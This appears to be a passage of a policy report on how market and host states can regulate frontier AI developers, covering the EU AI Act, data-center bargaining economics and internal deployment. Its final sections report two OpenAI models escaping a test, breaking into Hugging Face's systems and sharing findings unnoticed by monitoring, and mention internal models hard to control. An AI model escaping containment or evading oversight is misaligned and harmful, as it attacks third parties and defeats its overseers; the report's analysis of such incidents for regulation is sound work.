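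A frontier model looks more like LinkedIn, since one set of weights usually serves the whole world. The apps and features around it are closer to the hiring software. Despite their different conclusions, both forecasts therefore imply that the Act should have its strongest worldwide effect on how developers train, test and protect the model itself.

Crum doubts that the Act contains a fixed standard for others to adopt. In his view, the risks of AI are so uncertain that governments will experiment and learn from one another, which political scientists call experimentalist governance. The Act is mostly procedural. For example, it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify exactly how much risk is acceptable. Crum treats the Brussels Effect and experimentalism as points on a spectrum. The Code of Practice fits his account fairly well, since its safety chapter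 resembles policies that several developers had already written.

Another test is whether other governments copy the Act, an outcome scholars call the "de jure" Brussels Effect. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Anda Bologa found little copying. Peru had passed laws that echo the Act. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar bills, but neither had become law. South Korea had adopted the EU's language of risk and transparency, with fines capped at about €21,000. Britain, Japan and several others had chosen lighter rules.

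This will disappoint EU officials who hoped to write the world's AI rules, but it matters less for leverage over frontier developers. If OpenAI tests a model because of the EU and then sells the same model in Japan, Japanese users benefit whether or not their parliament has copied the Act.

### Do companies outside the EU follow the Act?

The broadest evidence from 2026 comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the public disclosures of 2,973 companies worldwide. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47 percent of those that cite the EU AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. American companies are the largest national group among them. The foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based" but significant.

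The 47 percent is a share of a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those refer to the Act, which makes roughly 205 companies. About 96 of them are outside the EU, or 3 percent of the whole sample.

Hajdari also writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, which cannot be true of all of them. The Act binds any company that offers an AI system in the EU, and many of the American firms in the data have large European businesses. When such a company cites the Act, it may just be obeying a law that applies to it. The data would show a Brussels Effect in Bradford's sense only if the company also followed the rules for customers outside the EU, which a mention in an annual report cannot establish.

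*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the same data, argues that running separate AI governance systems for different markets may be too complex and legally risky. But it notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services.

### What ended Italy's suspension of ChatGPT?

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, did not tell people about the collection, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI, which then had no office in the EU, blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

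In April, the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and added an age check for Italian users. The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after going offline.

OpenAI had no computers in Italy that the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, could have seized, but the threat of losing market access was enough to make the company comply. OpenAI risked losing access to more than Italy's 59 million people, because the other European data protection authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT and the dispute could have spread to their countries.

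But the changes were easy to make. OpenAI did not have to retrain its model, and the Garante did not settle whether the original data collection had been legal. OpenAI could make several of the changes after training and limit them to Italy or Europe. During the suspension, the company gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The Italian case may have sped up that decision, but OpenAI had other reasons to reassure its customers about privacy.

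The law behind the order was the GDPR. The AI Act was still a draft.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its handling of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had published its models' weights for anyone to download, so Italians could still run the models on their own computers or use them through other companies. A developer that gives its models away has less to lose from such an order than one that sells subscriptions.

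### Which products arrived late or not at all?

Companies have repeatedly kept new AI products out of the EU, usually for a few months. In some of the best-known cases, the reason they gave was a law other than the AI Act:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, four months after the US and Britain | Privacy questions from the Irish regulator |
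| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, according to Apple |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta's 2024 license denied EU-based companies the right to use them | "Unpredictable" regulation, according to Meta, during a dispute over privacy |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Arrived in February 2025, more than two months after the US | Unclear |

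The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, after all of these decisions, so the duties cannot have directly caused them. Companies may still have been preparing for the duties, and uncertainty about future rules can also delay a product.

The companies' explanations also deserve some caution, because Apple and Meta were both campaigning against EU digital rules at the time, and blaming a law for a missing product puts pressure on the politicians who wrote it. A delay can have causes unrelated to regulation, such as a shortage of computing power or the need to support more languages.

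Even so, the EU's size has not stopped developers from delaying releases there. Bard, Apple Intelligence and Sora all came to Europe eventually, which suggests that their makers wanted the market, but those companies were willing to go without it for a while. A safety regulator may find such a delay acceptable, since it gives the developer time to comply. It is less acceptable to a European business whose American competitors get a better tool several months earlier.

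### Who accepted the AI Act's rules for models?

The Code of Practice is the clearest case in which AI rules themselves led each developer to make a public decision. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the major Chinese developers were on the list.

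According to Hajdari, the Thomson Reuters Foundation attributes the American companies' cooperation to the prospect of continued access to the European market. That is surely part of the explanation, since the Code has no force outside the EU. But signing also required little change from some of them, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety frameworks by mid-2024, before the Act entered into force, and the Code includes many of the same measures. Their signatures show that the EU can get developers to formally commit to something close to their existing policies, but not that it could get them to stop a profitable activity.

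Meta's refusal was no withdrawal. The company continued to operate in Europe and remained bound by the Act.

Binding duties test compliance better than a voluntary code does, and compliance with them has been mixed. The Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had assessed 39 summaries and found another 20 missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* accuses large developers of evading the duty, which exists partly so that copyright holders can check whether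 companies have respected their wishes.

A summary costs very little compared with a frontier training run, so expense is unlikely to explain the gaps. Some developers may fear lawsuits over what a summary would reveal. Others may have judged that the Commission was unlikely to punish them, which was a reasonable guess before August 2026 because it could not yet fine them for this.

The AI Act gives the EU much less influence over a model that a developer does not want to sell widely. In 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected organizations. European banks and cybersecurity agencies had good reason to use them to find weaknesses before attackers did. But the Act sets conditions for selling a model and does not require developers to sell it to anyone. If Anthropic places such a model on the EU market, the Commission can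 demand access to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. A bank or national agency that wants to use the model for its own defense has no similar right and has to persuade Anthropic to give it access.

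## What does a developer lose if a host state turns against it?

If a host state refuses permission for a new data center, the developer has to build somewhere else and usually loses some time. If the state suddenly closes one that is already running, the developer can lose hundreds of millions of dollars a month, unless it can do the work elsewhere.

### What can a host demand before construction?

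Suppose a developer can build in country A or country B, and the site in A would earn it $50 million more. If A's government imposes a condition that costs the developer $40 million, it will still build there, but if the condition costs $60 million, it will choose B. A can demand at most its site's advantage over the next best one, regardless of the site's total value.

A financial model in the Carnegie report on AI infrastructure gives a rough idea of how large these advantages are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. They added its expected revenue over twelve years to its value at the end, subtracted the cost of the building, chips, electricity and taxes, and discounted later amounts by about 6 percent a year. In the United States, the site would be worth about $10 billion.

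A site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would be worth roughly $350 million, or about 3.5 percent, more than one in Texas. At 6 percent interest, that equals about $42 million a year for twelve years. If the Texas site is the developer's best alternative, the UAE could in theory demand up to that much before the developer chose Texas instead.

Delays quickly erase this advantage. In the same model, opening six months late costs an American site $353 million and sites in other countries similar amounts. A safety review that delayed construction in the UAE by six months would therefore erase about the whole advantage, even if the review itself were free. A host that wants both the project and the safety rule would do better to choose conditions the developer can meet while construction continues.

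The UAE's advantage may come largely from speed. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared 100-megawatt sites and found similar total costs in the UAE and the United States. It left out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection. The Carnegie model includes them in its "time to power," the time from a project's approval to its first operation. It estimates this at 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Governments can shorten the wait by moving a project up the queue for electricity, and they can ask for something in return.

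The $350 million figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions, however. A 5 percent rise in revenue increases the site's value by about 8.5 percent, so a revenue difference of only 2 percent between two sites would equal the UAE's whole advantage. The model assumes revenue is the same everywhere, although cloud prices in most of the ten countries varied within a 10 percent band in January 2026. The UAE's timeline also depends heavily on one project, Stargate UAE, a large campus planned for OpenAI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the model's general trends more than any single number.

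The model's main scenario also leaves out the war with Iran that began in February 2026. If the war delays construction by six months and makes shipping and insurance more expensive, the UAE site becomes worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In a longer war, the gap grows to 7.8 percent. In either case, the UAE would have to offer something extra to attract the developer, and could not expect to extract anything from it.

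Most hosts are in that weaker position already. In the model, a one-year delay drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India. The delay reduces the site's value by about 5.5 percent, so all three countries must be within about 5.5 percent of the United States. A developer that dislikes Finland's conditions can go to Canada with little loss. Germany, where a typical project takes 42 months, ranks last and has no advantage to bargain with unless the developer has another reason to be there, such as customers whose data must stay in the country.

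Hosts also compete for data-center investment. Brookings describes countries that offer fast power, simpler permits and large subsidies. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than $500 million. A government offering incentives this large to win a project has little power to make demands of the developer.

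Hosts gain power when good sites are scarce. If the developer's next best site is just as good but would open a year later, the first host can demand up to $543 million, the model's estimate of the developer's loss from a one-year delay. Such delays may become more common. Grid connections for large sites already take years in much of Europe, and several American states are considering moratoriums on new data centers, according to Brookings.

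### Why might the host's power grow after construction?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that a foreign investor's bargain with a host government tends to turn against the investor. He called this the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can choose among several countries before it invests, so governments offer it good terms. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or even seize the property.

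*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes two further reasons for the shift. If the mine turns out to be very profitable, people in the host country see large sums going abroad and may feel the original deal was too generous. Local firms may also learn enough to run the mine themselves, which makes the foreign company easier to replace.

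Economists call the more general danger the hold-up problem. Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to dig and then earns $200 million a year after running costs. Before digging, the company would refuse to invest under any tax that kept it from recovering the $1 billion. Afterwards, that money is a sunk cost, which the company cannot recover by leaving. The company will keep the mine open as long as it earns anything after running costs and tax, so the government can take nearly all of the $200 million a year.

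A developer that expects a host state to turn against it may ask for better terms at the start or refuse to invest. A long contract helps, but it can't cover every future tax and regulation, and it is hard to enforce against a government. The government's main reason for restraint is that it may want more investment later. In economic models of repeated bargaining, fear of hold-up keeps investment too low at first, but investment grows as the relationship continues.

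### Did the bargain turn against companies in other industries?

Vernon's theory works best for mining and oil, where host governments nationalized many foreign companies in the early 1970s. Even there, some companies lost much less than others. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, another American company, had no such allies in Chile and received nothing, according to a study that Eden and colleagues cite.

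In the 1980s, the Canadian government tried to take more control of the oil industry through its National Energy Program. Oil companies protected themselves by moving drilling rigs out of the country, canceling new investments and getting the US government to take their side. Eden and colleagues count this as a victory for the companies. They could not move the oil fields, but the fields were worth much less to Canada without rigs and new investment.

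The theory is less accurate for manufacturing. Kobrin (1987) concluded in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* that bargains weaken very slowly in industries with changing technology and globally integrated companies. The companies' power may even increase. A study of foreign carmakers in Mexico found that the government was strongest when the companies first wanted to enter, because it controlled access to Mexican customers. The carmakers gained power once local suppliers and dealers depended on them.

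By 2004, most scholars of international business thought the theory was no longer useful. Eden and colleagues wanted to keep it as a special case of a broader model, in which companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies and either side can gain.

An AI data center has features of both kinds of industry. Its building and power connection are as immovable as a mine, but its chips can be moved out like the Canadian rigs, and the technology changes quickly. A government that seized the site would get chips that soon become outdated, and would need one foreign company to replace them and another to supply updated AI models. This makes seizing a data center much less attractive than seizing a copper mine was, because copper sells for the same price whoever digs it up.

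### How much of a data center can leave?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use estimates that put chips, servers and other computing equipment at 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data center. Suppose a 100-megawatt site costs $5 billion, with $3.75 billion for the computing equipment and $1.25 billion for everything else. If the developer leaves, it can take the equipment but has to abandon most of the rest.

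The share that stays behind is even smaller over the site's full life. Companies replace the computing equipment every three to six years, and the Carnegie model assumes four. Over twelve years, the owner of this site would buy three sets of equipment, for $11.25 billion if each set costs the same, but would pay for the building only once. The building would then account for about a tenth of the total investment.

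The developer and the host can bargain again each time the equipment is replaced. Suppose the host makes an unwelcome demand just after the site reaches full capacity, and moving the equipment would take six months. In the model, a full 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so leaving would cost the developer about $1.2 billion in revenue, plus the $1.25 billion building. The developer might therefore accept a demand that cost it $2 billion, though before construction it would have rejected any that cost more than $350 million.

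Four years later, the equipment is due for replacement anyway. The developer can prepare a building in another country, send the new chips there and run the old ones until the new site opens, so it loses little revenue. If the old building was designed to last fifteen years, the developer abandons eleven fifteenths of its value, or about $0.9 billion. If it leaves at the next replacement instead, it abandons about $0.6 billion. The host's power jumps when the site opens and then tends to fall, whereas Vernon expected it to keep growing. An expansion of the site would raise it again.

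Moving chips is harder than this example suggests. The newest ones sit in heavy, liquid-cooled racks that few older buildings can support. Power is also scarce, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company's biggest problem is a shortage of power rather than a surplus of chips. A developer that gets its equipment out may therefore have nowhere to run it. The host could also stop the shipment at the border, although that would frighten other investors.

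The loss may fall on the data-center operator instead of the developer. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* analyzes sites where customers bring their own servers. At these sites, the operator has sunk its money into the building, so it is the easier target for hold-up. A developer that also rents its chips has even less property in the country and may be able to leave when its contract ends.

### How much would a closure cost?

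A host state can delay a developer's revenue or destroy it. If the state blocks a site before construction, the developer usually hasn't received the chips yet, because they tend to arrive near the end of the project. The developer can send them to another site and still earn twelve years of revenue, starting later. If the state closes a running site, the developer has already paid for the chips and earns nothing from them while they are off. Running them longer cannot fully make up for this, because newer chips will have lowered the price of their computing.

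The table compares three cases. The calculations assume that an equally good replacement for the blocked site would open six months later than planned, and that a developer with spare capacity would need a week to move its work.

| What the host does | What the developer loses | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the site before construction | Site value, because revenue arrives six months late | About $350 million | About $3.5 billion |
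| Closes a running site when the developer has spare capacity elsewhere | One week of revenue | About $50 million | About $500 million |
| Closes a running site for six months when the developer has no spare capacity | Six months of revenue | About $1.2 billion | About $12 billion |

The figures for one gigawatt are simply ten times larger, which is a reasonable first estimate because Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that most data-center costs rise in proportion to capacity. The lost revenue is close to the lost profit because closing the site saves the developer little. It has already paid for the chips, and electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the model's main American scenario.

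A host's threat to close a site is much weaker if the developer has spare capacity. Suppose a safety rule would cost the developer $100 million, and the host threatens to close a 100-megawatt site if the developer refuses to comply. Without spare capacity, the developer should comply if it thinks the chance of closure is above about 8 percent. With spare capacity, closure would cost it only $50 million, so it would refuse even if it were certain that the host would carry out the threat.

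A developer with many small sites may have enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one, even without planning for it. The Carnegie model assumes that chips do paid work about 70 percent of the time. At that rate, a developer with ten 100-megawatt sites could lose one and do all the work at the other nine by running them at 78 percent. The loss might still cause trouble at busy hours, or if it interrupted a training run that needed all its chips in one place.

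A gigawatt is much harder to replace. If a developer with 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, also ran its chips at 70 percent and then lost one gigawatt, about a third of its work would have to stop, even with the remaining chips running at 100 percent. A host with one gigawatt-scale campus can therefore have more leverage over a developer than several hosts with small sites, unless those hosts act together.

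The loss also depends on when the closure happens and how long it lasts. Monthly revenue from 100 megawatts of capacity could fall from nearly $200 million to the tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips, so a threat of closure is strongest soon after new chips arrive. Building a replacement from scratch in the United States would take about two years to get the first chips running and roughly another year to reach full capacity. Two years of revenue at the initial rate would be nearly $5 billion, although falling prices would reduce the total.

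All of these figures are for the owner of the chips, whose revenue in the model is the rent the chips could earn. Suppose instead that a developer rents the chips, pays $200 million a month for computing, and has OpenAI's gross margin of 39 percent. If computing is its only direct cost, the site supports about $330 million in monthly sales. A closure would cost the developer about $130 million a month if it could stop paying rent, and $330 million if it could not.

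The model leaves out some of the losses a frontier developer would care about most. A company that loses a training cluster may release its next model late and lose customers to a competitor. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this compounding effect but do not estimate its cost. The developer could still sell in the host country from computers elsewhere, unless the government also shut it out of the market.

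### How do companies protect themselves?

The simplest protection is to spread computing across several countries. Manufacturers have long spread their operations this way so that no single government has too much leverage over them, as Eden and colleagues note. AI companies also have reason to do it to prepare for power failures and military attacks. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Spreading computing for these reasons also helps a company prepare for a hostile regulator.

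But keeping a new 100-megawatt site empty as a reserve would cost a developer nearly $200 million a month in possible revenue. It is much cheaper to fill the reserve with work that can wait, such as some research experiments, and stop that work in an emergency.

Developers can also protect themselves by building in stages. If a developer plans a one-gigawatt campus but starts with 100 megawatts, the host has a reason to treat it well in order to get the other 900. After each stage, the developer has more to lose and the host has less construction still to come. By the last stage, the promise of future construction no longer protects the developer, although the host may still want it to keep replacing the chips.

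Contracts provide some protection. An agreement with the government can fix tax rates or promise compensation if certain rules change. A rental agreement can let the developer leave if the power arrives late or the operator loses its permit. But a developer that has agreed to pay rent for ten years, whether or not it uses the site, is almost as stuck as the owner.

Many countries have also signed investment treaties, which often let a foreign company take a government to international arbitration for, say, seizing its property without compensation. Arbitration makes seizure more expensive for the host, but a case can take years, and an AI developer that wins receives money rather than the computing power it needed. A tribunal may also reject a claim against a genuine safety rule that applies equally to domestic and foreign firms.

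Local allies may help sooner. Kennecott's experience in Chile suggests that a company does better when people inside and outside the country would suffer if the government mistreated it. For a data center, these could include the utility that sells it electricity, the town that taxes it and local businesses that run software there. A joint venture with a state-owned company would make the government share the losses, but it might also give the government more information about the site and more influence over it, which the developer may not want.

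Insurance can cover some of the remaining risk, but insurers charge more when the danger is obvious. After the war with Iran began, one estimate put the price of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million of coverage, nineteen times the earlier price. At that rate, fully insuring the $5 billion site would cost $250 million, which is most of the UAE's advantage over the United States in the peacetime model.

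### What happened to Stargate UK?

A developer can protect itself most easily by leaving before it has spent much. OpenAI did this in Britain in April 2026, when it paused Stargate UK. It had announced the project seven months earlier with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British data-center company Nscale. They planned to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

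The project was small for OpenAI. If the chips used as much power as those at its Stargate site in Texas, the first 8,000 would have needed about 16 megawatts, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy," as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright rules for AI. The energy complaint is plausible, since industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States. In the Carnegie model, an American site that had to pay three times its current electricity price would lose nearly $900 million in value. A typical British project also takes ten months longer to open. Britain therefore had little or no advantage over the next best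 site to use in bargaining with OpenAI.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for the pause. Bloomberg reported that the company was cutting back its spending plans before a stock-market listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision. A company that wants to save money has an incentive to blame the host's policies, especially if it wants them changed.

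OpenAI had apparently sunk very little into Stargate UK. An investigation by *The Guardian* found that the company seemed never to have visited the most important site before announcing the project (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026). According to a Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), official records showed no meeting between OpenAI or Nscale and the local authority in North Tyneside. The summary adds that £20 billion of the £30 billion in "potential investment" that the British government had advertised was purely hypothetical.

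People familiar with the planning told *The Guardian* that the government had rushed the companies into an agreement because it wanted a big announcement for President Trump's visit in September 2025. The agreement was only a memorandum of understanding, which usually creates few binding duties, and OpenAI could pause the project with a short statement. The government had already promoted the project as a milestone in cooperation with the United States, so it may have lost more from the pause than OpenAI did, at least politically.

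OpenAI's pause of its British project shows how easily a developer can leave at this stage, and how a host's wish for investment can give the company leverage. OpenAI publicly named copyright rules as an obstacle while Britain still hoped it would come back. The pause doesn't show how a developer would react to a hostile host, since Britain wanted the project and had not threatened OpenAI.

Tenant changes were common at Nscale's other sites that spring. In Norway, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity originally intended for OpenAI, which said it would still get computing power there through Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. In London, Google was reportedly going to rent the capacity OpenAI had left open. If a host or operator can replace a tenant this quickly, a developer's threat to leave is also weaker.

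A replacement is not always available. In October 2026, Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's £2 billion data center in Loughton, near London, after the expected date for grid power slipped to the 2030s (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). It could look for power in another country. Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton, where it no longer had an announced tenant.

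## What can a host state reach that a market regulator cannot?

Even a threat to cost a developer billions of dollars may have no bearing on the activity that worries a government. For example, the EU can bar a dangerous model from its market, but that does little about a model the developer never planned to sell there. A host state can shut down the computers that run such a model, but only if they are on its territory.

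The table compares what each kind of state can regulate. The market column describes the EU AI Act. The host column describes what a state could regulate if it passed a law, since governments have so far mostly treated data centers as buildings that need land, water and electricity.

| Activity | Market state | Host state |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Yes, if the developer sells the model there | Yes, if the run takes place on its territory |
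| Internal deployment | Disputed | Yes, if the model runs on its territory |
| A model sold only in other countries | No | Yes, if the developer trains or runs it on its territory |
| A model sold locally but run abroad | Yes | No |

The last row is the ordinary case for the AI Act, which applies to a chatbot hosted in Texas because its customers are in Europe. Hosting data centers gives a government no leverage over a chatbot that runs elsewhere. Norway could host ten times as much computing as it does now and still be unable to inspect or switch off a model in Texas, even if every Norwegian adult used it. It would need a rule about what companies may offer to Norwegians, and would then be acting as a market state. A law requiring companies to serve Norwegians from servers in Norway would also be a market rule, because it would set a condition for selling there.

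By contrast, a host state can regulate a model even if it is sold only in other countries. Suppose a developer trains a model in Canada and sells it only in Japan. The AI Act would not apply, but Canada could forbid the training run or require safety tests before the developer ran the model on Canadian computers. An EU member state would have less freedom to do this, because one purpose of the AI Act is to stop national governments from adding their own restrictions on AI.

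The "no" for market states in that row comes from the AI Act's limited scope, and the EU could write a broader law. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence covers some very large foreign companies because of their sales in Europe, and it addresses human-rights and environmental harm in their operations worldwide. A similar AI law could require any developer with European customers to test all of its models, including a model sold only in Japan. The law still could not reach a developer with no business in Europe.

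### How far back into training do the EU's rules go?

A developer that sells a model in the EU has many duties that cover work it did long before the sale. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which the model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. The life cycle does not include smaller experiments before that run.

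The duties to manage systemic risks and follow a copyright policy apply from then on, and the technical documentation must describe the training. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold of 10^25 operations should keep checking in case the total rises above it.

The Code of Practice goes a little further for companies that sign it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Their reports to the AI Office must also describe how they have used the model, including any use in developing other models. A market regulator can therefore learn something about what happens inside a company, but only if the company sells the model.

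The developer in the earlier example starts training on 1 March 2027 and plans to release the model in Europe on 1 September. It notifies the Commission in March. In August it decides the model is too dangerous to sell and keeps it for its own researchers. The Commission knows the model exists and roughly how much computing went into it, but its right to ask for more information is doubtful, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that planned from the start to keep the model internal could argue that it never had to notify anyone.

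The guidelines may bring some unreleased models back under the Act, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run, before or after release, as one model. If a company sells one version in Europe and keeps a stronger version from the same run for itself, the duty to manage risks arguably covers both. A model from a new pre-training run would count as separate, so selling the older model would not bring the new one under the Act.

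### How much do the companies keep to themselves?

These questions mattered less when developers released their best models soon after finishing them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

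The report's sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither company denies having stronger models in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. An Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is public evidence of what these models can do.

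One case came to light in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks, and data generation. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell.

The gap between internal and public models is not new. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and cites the evaluation group METR's estimate that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of public ones. A two-month delay is a nuisance for a regulator, but a law that depends on a sale may never apply if the company never releases the model.

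A model can do harm even if only its developer uses it. It may have access to the company's code and servers, and developers increasingly use such models to build the next generation. Pistillo describes the fear that AI systems designing their own successors could improve so quickly that people could no longer understand or control them. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act has no equally clear provision.

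### Does the AI Act cover models that never leave the company?

Lawyers on both sides can find support in Recital 97 of the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

A model that only summarizes meetings for managers in San Francisco seems to fit this exemption. The exemption probably does not cover a model that maintains the software behind a chatbot used by Europeans, because the chatbot is a service to others, or one that ranks job applicants for an office in Dublin, because the ranking affects their rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise treats internal use as placing the model on the market if that use is essential to a product or affects the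 rights of people in the Union.

The exemption may not help frontier developers, because under the next sentence of the recital, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read broadly, that sentence removes the exemption for the most capable models, though it could also be read to cover only models that are already within the Act's scope for some other reason. The broad reading is less secure because the sentence is only in the preamble.

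Pistillo finds a stronger argument in the Act's articles. The Act also applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". Developers usually give employees a model built into a system, such as a coding assistant with access to files and tools. If engineers in Dublin use that assistant, the company has arguably put it into service in the EU, and Recital 97 then treats the model inside it as being on the market.

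The answer would then depend on where the developer's employees work. If only engineers in San Francisco use the assistant, the argument is much weaker, although the Act also covers some AI systems abroad whose output people use in the Union. A developer could avoid the question by keeping its strongest model and that model's output away from its European offices. Pistillo calls the issue open and concedes that few people would naturally describe a company's own use of a model as placing it on the market.

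Developers could also rely on the Act's exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, but does not define that term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. On this view, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception, but not one that helps to design the next commercial chatbot. But the line between science and product development is hard to draw in AI, because a discovery from a small experiment can become part of next year's product.

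The Commission has not settled whether internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that such use might count and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty."

Even with a favorable ruling, the Commission could not withdraw from the European market a model that isn't sold there. It could still order the developer to reduce the model's risks, but its leverage would depend on the company's other sales in Europe, whereas a host state could switch off the computers on its territory.

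### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident?

Two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. Stan calls the incident the first documented case of its kind.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters recounts a conference talk in which two OpenAI employees said that separate copies of the model had been sharing their findings with one another. OpenAI's own monitoring did not catch this. It came to light only about two months later, after unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage.

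Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Those powers took effect only in August, but the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year.

It is unclear whether that duty covered this incident. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI had to secure Sol and report serious incidents involving it, because Sol was on sale in Europe. Küsters thinks the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules, since the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The two accounts focus on different models, and even Sol may not have been on sale when the tests took place, well before the disclosure.

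The Act might also apply to the incident because its exemption for tests before release does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the models attacked a real company. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data about its system, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. The most demanding tests of an AI model also tend to happen before its release, so a reporting rule that applies only once the model is on sale will miss some of the most important accidents.

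### Would a host state have known sooner?

Suppose OpenAI had run the tests in a Norwegian data center. Norway would have had clear authority over the building, but its officials would have had little chance of spotting a problem that OpenAI's monitoring had missed. A Norwegian law on incidents could have required OpenAI to report the problem even for an unreleased model, but the report would have come only after OpenAI noticed it.

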